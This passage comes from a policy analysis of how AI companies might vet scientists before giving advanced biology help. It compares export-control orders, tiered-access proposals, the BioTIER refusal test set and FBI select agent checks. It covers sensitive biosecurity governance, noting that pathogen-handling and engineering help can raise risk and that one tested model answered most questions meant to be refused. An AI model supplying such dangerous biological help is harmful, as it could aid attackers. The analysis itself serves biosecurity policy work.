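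Nationality is also a poor substitute for the five things a credential might show. It helps to identify a person, but it provides no evidence of a clean record, competence, oversight or legitimate purpose. Select agent law uses it much more sparingly. Under the June order, a British virologist with approval to handle Ebola virus in an American laboratory could not have used Fable 5 without a licence, even to edit a paper. The order placed no such condition on an American whom nobody had vetted. (Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so the British scientist would have escaped the restriction by holding a green card.)

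The legal basis was new as well. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying it to all foreign persons worldwide. In three earlier opinions, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user received no underlying code or technology. A bill before Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

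The dispute matters for biology because most trusted access is remote use of a hosted model. If the department has this power, it could restrict access to a biology model by nationality with a letter to one company, whereas new FBI checks on AI users would need an act of Congress.

The government relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations that regained access operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Fable 5 was due to return worldwide on 1 July, according to Digit.fyi.

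The exemption made access depend on the user's employer rather than nationality. A French engineer at an approved American organisation could use Mythos 5, but an equally qualified engineer of any nationality at a firm without approval could not. This rule is closer to how the AI companies vet biology users, and is easier to run because the organisation already knows who works for it.

Location still affected access after the formal export controls ended. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 later in the year, it offered the model only to US organisations and was working with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad. A vaccine laboratory in Germany could therefore apply to OpenAI's biodefence programme but had to wait for Mythos.

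## Proposals to use existing certifications for AI access

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly vet organisations, and neither has said how much an FBI approval would count. Outside researchers have been more specific about the proof they would accept. Wybitul suggests government certificates for handling dangerous pathogens, which is the closest proposal to relying on a check like the FBI's. Most of the other proposals would base access on a scientist's employer and project instead.

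### A certificate for the riskiest questions

Wybitul's system would refuse ambiguous biology requests by default and tell users what proof would unlock an answer. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone. For moderate-risk content, such as protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, users would have to prove who they were through a commercial identity service or ORCID, a registry of researchers, for less than $2 each. The identity check would deter some people and give investigators a name if something went wrong. High-risk content, such as information on viral surface proteins, would require a biosafety certificate, such as a government certification for handling pathogens that need high-containment laboratories.

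Wybitul doesn't name a particular scheme. Select agent approval is probably the nearest equivalent for an American scientist, but it fits the example badly because many people who study viral surface proteins don't need it.

Wybitul concedes that some legitimate researchers could not get a certificate because their country doesn't offer one, and suggests that companies approve them manually in the meantime. But a vaccine designer in Boston who doesn't handle select agents can't get one either, and waiting would not change that, so companies would need a permanent alternative way to approve such researchers.

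If a company asks for a certificate only where it would otherwise refuse everybody, no user is worse off, which is a good answer to the complaint that certificates are a burden. They become a burden when the company demands them for answers that people now get freely. Even then, Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The effect would differ greatly between users, though, since a virologist might encounter the rule all day.

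Wybitul also proposes that experts split a dangerous task into parts, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it, purifying it and using specialised equipment, and rate each part separately. A company could then ask for a pathogen-handling certificate only for the parts that involve handling pathogens.

### Affiliation, publications and project plans

NTI's framework sorts specialised biological AI tools into four risk levels. It requires less proof when the developer hosts the tool, because the developer can then monitor how people use it.

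| Risk level and example | Proof needed to use a hosted tool | Proof needed to download the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether proteins will interact | None | None |
| 2: a general model of protein or genetic sequences, not validated by experiment | None | Contact details and an affiliation |
| 3: designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Contact details and an affiliation | Also firmer proof of identity and a link to the scientific community |
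| 4: trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Also firmer proof of identity and a link to the scientific community | Also a specific project that needs the tool |

An institutional email address or membership of a relevant group can establish affiliation. For firmer proof of identity, the developer could telephone the user or check a government-issued document. Publications, conference talks or an employer's research mission would link the user to science. To confirm a project, the developer could look at grant documents or speak to a colleague who knows the plans.

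None of NTI's levels requires a search of criminal or intelligence records. The vaccine designer could qualify at all four. A select agent approval would mainly help its holder support a claim of affiliation. DNA synthesis companies are stricter than NTI's top level. When a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for a biosafety officer's signed approval. An AI company could also ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer, who would know the laboratory's work.

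NTI based the framework on six interviews with developers and funders who had set up or considered access controls. It then conducted 15 interviews about a draft and held a workshop in September 2025. The interviews are good evidence of the practical difficulties, but they can't show whether the checks would stop an attacker.

Fair access was a central concern. Tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to judge the evidence. Another said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves because they feared their research interests would lead to funding cuts or intimidation. Requiring an FBI check would make both problems worse, because applicants need an American laboratory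 to sponsor them and must give the government their fingerprints.

Other researchers doubt that this kind of control is practical yet. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, argued that it probably did not suit the design tools of the time. Security experts had not defined the threats clearly enough for developers to know which tools to restrict or whom to admit, and academic groups could not afford to run the checks. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, adds that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing their tools openly.

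Cost and academic incentives matter less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which already host their models and vet customers. Rivera's point about undefined threats still applies to them, because a company worried about novices would require different proof than one worried about experts.

### Institutions that vouch for their scientists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) bases its proposal on the rules that require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. A scientist would apply through an employer, which would confirm the scientist's identity, role and purpose. The company hosting the AI tool would keep a list of trusted institutions. In choosing them, it might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is subject to oversight, or a good compliance record. An institution could also sponsor an independent researcher, but could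 lose its own access if that researcher misused the tool.

The host would refuse anyone convicted under biological weapons laws or named on certain government lists, such as those of sanctioned people and foreign terrorist organisations. These grounds are much narrower than the nine that bar people from access to select agents. An old fraud conviction or recent marijuana use, for example, would not disqualify someone.

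After admitting a scientist, the host would compare the tool's outputs with the scientist's declared purpose. If someone developing a flu vaccine generated sequences resembling influenza proteins, a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences would prompt closer questions if the user had claimed to study mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The host would also look for patterns over time, but a person would have to review the case before the host suspended anyone. Companies could share the names of users they had removed.

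This monitoring helps assess whether a user's purpose is legitimate, which the FBI check barely does. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends tying access to verified purposes as well as verified users, with logs and institutional review. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a government could set up a front institution and that a patient insider with a real research job might escape notice.

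The Federal Select Agent Program has been cited as a precedent for letting institutions decide who gets access to biological AI, guided by federal rules. The precedent is weaker than that suggests, because a laboratory can refuse or remove someone but can't give anyone access to select agents until the programme has approved them. The programme is instead a precedent for combining an employer's supervision with a government security check.

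### Restrictions on data and on select agent questions

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data used to train biological models. Its Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4, and level 0, which covers most biological data, carries no restrictions. The levels would apply only to newly created data.

At level 1, the data provider would manage access and keep logs. Level 2 would add accreditation of the user's identity, and level 3 would add approval of the particular use. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity, and it would require "pre-screening". At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing system, and only checked results could leave it.

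An FBI-style search could form part of the pre-screening, although Bloomfield and colleagues don't specify which records to examine. Select agent approval itself would be a poor match because some viruses with pandemic potential are not on the select agent list. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the paper, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should be able to download such data anonymously.

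Under the proposal, officials would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, since sharing it quickly could save lives. An AI company that required FBI approval would need a similar emergency exception, because scientists joining the response might not have time to get approved.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, deal directly with what a chatbot should answer. They wrote 542 test questions in three groups:

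- 249 about the most dangerous subjects, such as getting around DNA synthesis screening. Models should refuse these for everyone except researchers testing the safeguards.
- 149 about other dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models could answer these for verified scientists with institutional oversight.
- 144 that models should answer for anyone.

They also tagged questions about select agents so that a company could keep restricting content on the most consequential agents, even for verified scientists. This is almost the reverse of using FBI approval as a credential, since a researcher the government has approved to handle anthrax bacteria might get help with engineering other microbes but not those bacteria.

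One argument for this rule is that the content would do great harm if a scientist shared an account or an impostor got into it, two of the problems that Marshall and colleagues identify with verified access. Another is that anthrax researchers can turn to colleagues and laboratory protocols instead. But the rule would deny them AI help where they have the clearest professional need for it.

Their results also show a limit to what any credential can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive of the 52 models they tested, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the public. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct, and the strongest hosted models may give much better ones. Credentials therefore mainly restrict access to help that weaker, more permissive models can't provide.

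### Four rules and three applicants

An AI company could use FBI approval in at least four ways. Three applicants show how much the choice matters:

- **An anthrax researcher** with approval tests antibiotics on live anthrax bacteria at a university.
- **A vaccine designer** without approval works on seasonal flu proteins at a small biotechnology company that holds no select agents.
- **An animal-care worker** with approval feeds infected animals and cleans their cages at the same university as the anthrax researcher, but does no research.

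| How the company uses approval | Anthrax researcher | Vaccine designer | Animal-care worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires it of everyone | Meets the requirement | Refused | Meets the requirement |
| Treats it as sufficient | Gets all advanced biology help | Refused, unless there is another route | Gets all advanced biology help |
| Accepts it as one form of background evidence, and also asks for a project | Admitted | Admitted with other evidence, such as an employer's check | Refused for lack of a project |
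| Adds it as a condition for a narrow top tier | Can get general and top-tier help | Can get general help only | Refused for lack of a project |

Requiring every user to have select agent approval would wrongly exclude the vaccine designer, who has an ordinary professional use for the model but no way to apply for the check. The company would also still have to decide which approval holders need advanced help.

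**Treating approval as sufficient** would be the simplest rule to run, because the company would only have to confirm the approval and unlock the account. But the rule would also give an approved animal-care worker advanced help with virus engineering, which has nothing to do with the job.

Accepting approval as one form of evidence gives sensible results for all three. The anthrax researcher's approval would replace a commercial background check, and the designer's employer could arrange such a check instead. Both would still have to describe their work and name someone who oversees it. The two checks would not be equal, because an employer can't search classified FBI files. An AI company could reasonably accept that difference, since everyone would face the same questions about purpose and the same monitoring. The benefit would be modest, because only a few thousand scientists would skip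 one step of an application.

**Adding approval for a narrow top tier** would suit practical help with growing, purifying and handling live select agents. The vaccine designer would lose no access, because flu proteins would fall outside the tier. The AI company would also have to match the help to the project, so that approval for anthrax work did not give access to instructions for Ebola virus. The animal-care worker might need to know how to disinfect a cage or what to do after a bite, but a company should give such safety advice to anyone.

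In the top tier, much of the value would come from the laboratory confirming the project. A registered laboratory can't lawfully let a scientist work with live anthrax without approval, so a reliable letter describing the work already implies that the scientist has it. Also requiring proof of approval would take an American applicant little effort and make the letter slightly harder to fake. The requirement would exclude foreign scientists unless the company accepted equivalent approvals from their own countries.

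### If holders already have the pathogens

The best argument for treating approval as sufficient doesn't depend on the FBI being good at finding dangerous people. It concerns how much a model adds to what the person can already do:

added risk = chance that the user is an attacker × extra harm the model makes possible

An anthrax researcher already has the bacteria, the equipment and the training, so refusing to explain how to grow anthrax to that researcher protects nobody. If the model enables almost no extra harm, the added risk is small even if the FBI check misses most attackers. The government has also accepted the larger risk of giving the researcher live bacteria, so it seems odd for a company to withhold text.

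This argument is convincing for help with tasks the researcher already performs, but much weaker for everything else a general-purpose model can help with. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so an anthrax researcher who wanted to start an epidemic would need a different pathogen and different skills. A model could supply some of those skills. Wybitul cites a 2025 study in which frontier models showed more practical knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. The Frontier Model Forum argues that AI agents could also take over much of the specialist work of running biological design tools.

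The argument fails for the animal-care worker, who can reach infected animals but may not know how to isolate, grow or modify the pathogens they carry. Expert instructions from a model could supply that knowledge. Access to a pathogen can therefore make a model's help more dangerous, because the user has already overcome one of the main obstacles.

The government accepted the risk of giving anthrax to a scientist who passed the FBI check on the assumption that laboratory controls would apply, and those controls don't cover an AI model used at home.

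Experiments can partly answer how much models add to an expert's abilities. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and judged that it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. The model did not cross Anthropic's separate threshold, which covers help for experts and novel weapons. This supports the argument for trusting people who already have the skills, at least for that model, but Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

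Marshall and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. It found no clear overall improvement, but many participants failed with or without AI, which made a difference hard to detect. The trial did not measure how much the models would help an experienced pathogen scientist, and those models are now old.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, recommends measuring how much AI helps different groups of users and linking access levels to thresholds set in advance. An AI company could test select agent scientists as one such group, using pathogens they don't normally handle. If AI helped them little, approval would be a better reason to relax the safeguards. Until a company has such results, the argument supports giving approved scientists help within their existing projects. The company would need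 to know what those projects are, so approval alone isn't enough.

### Opening the FBI check to other scientists

A fifth option, which could help the vaccine designer, is for the government to let people outside registered laboratories apply for the FBI check. Feldman and colleagues discuss a similar approach for the riskiest biological AI models, in which a federal body, perhaps within the Department of Energy or the CDC, would vet individual researchers. Institutions could still do most of the vetting, with the government providing a second review. They consider this the most rigorous version of their scheme but the hardest to set up, because it would need dedicated money, infrastructure and staff.

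Using the FBI's existing search would take an act of Congress, which would have to settle several questions:

- **Who could apply.** An employer with a biosafety committee could act as sponsor, as in *Know Your Scientist*. Otherwise Congress would have to let individuals apply for themselves.
- **What would disqualify them.** Instead of reusing the nine automatic bars, Congress might prefer to let officials weigh the age and relevance of a conviction, as Canada does.
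- **Who would receive the result.** The law would have to allow the government to tell an AI company about an approval and about its later withdrawal.
- **How people could challenge a refusal.** Losing access to a widely used research tool could damage a career.

Bloomfield and colleagues draw on experience at the National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. Scientists find the committees' refusals difficult or impossible to appeal. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend guaranteed deadlines, an appeal to a neutral body, and rules that cover private as well as government-funded research. They also urge governments to be wary of restricting access to data, partly because free expression is important. A law that made access to a chatbot depend on an FBI security check would raise the same concern.

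Staffing would depend on the number of applicants. In late 2003, a permanent FBI team of nine could complete about 500 checks a month, or roughly 670 a year per team member. The table applies that rate to two groups who would renew every three years, at an assumed cost of $200,000 a year per analyst, including overheads.

| Who applies | Checks a year | Analysts | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scientists seeking top-tier access | About 1,700 | 2–3 | About $0.5 million |
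| All 150,000–220,000 US microbiologists, biochemists and medical scientists | 50,000–73,000 | 75–110 | $15–22 million |

These figures are rough. Better software may have made analysts faster since 2003, but the FBI now searches more sources. The estimate also leaves out computer systems, appeals and the staff who would deal with AI companies. If all the scientists in the larger group applied in the first year, the FBI would need about three times as many analysts that year, and it struggled with a much smaller rush in 2003.

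The cost is small by the standards of the AI industry, which could cover it through fees. The benefits of the check are less certain. If between 0.4% and 0.9% of the larger group failed, the FBI would turn away roughly 600 to 2,000 people. Judging by the reasons for refusal in 2024, few of these cases would have anything to do with an intention to misuse biology. The check would also not help most scientists abroad.

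Opening the check to a few thousand people is easier to justify, particularly if they want help that a company would otherwise refuse to everyone. If Congress created a new check for scientists, the same approval could also count towards access to sensitive federal data. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes replacing federal agencies' separate agreements for using biological data with one tiered framework.

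Searching only the terrorist watchlist, as the government did for chemical workers, would be cheaper. If an AI company combined this search with an employer's confirmation of the scientist's project, the vaccine designer could qualify without the full FBI check. But the search would miss most criminal records, and the government would still have to agree to run it. The Department of Homeland Security has declined to restart voluntary vetting for chemical companies, so AI companies might need Congress to act here too.
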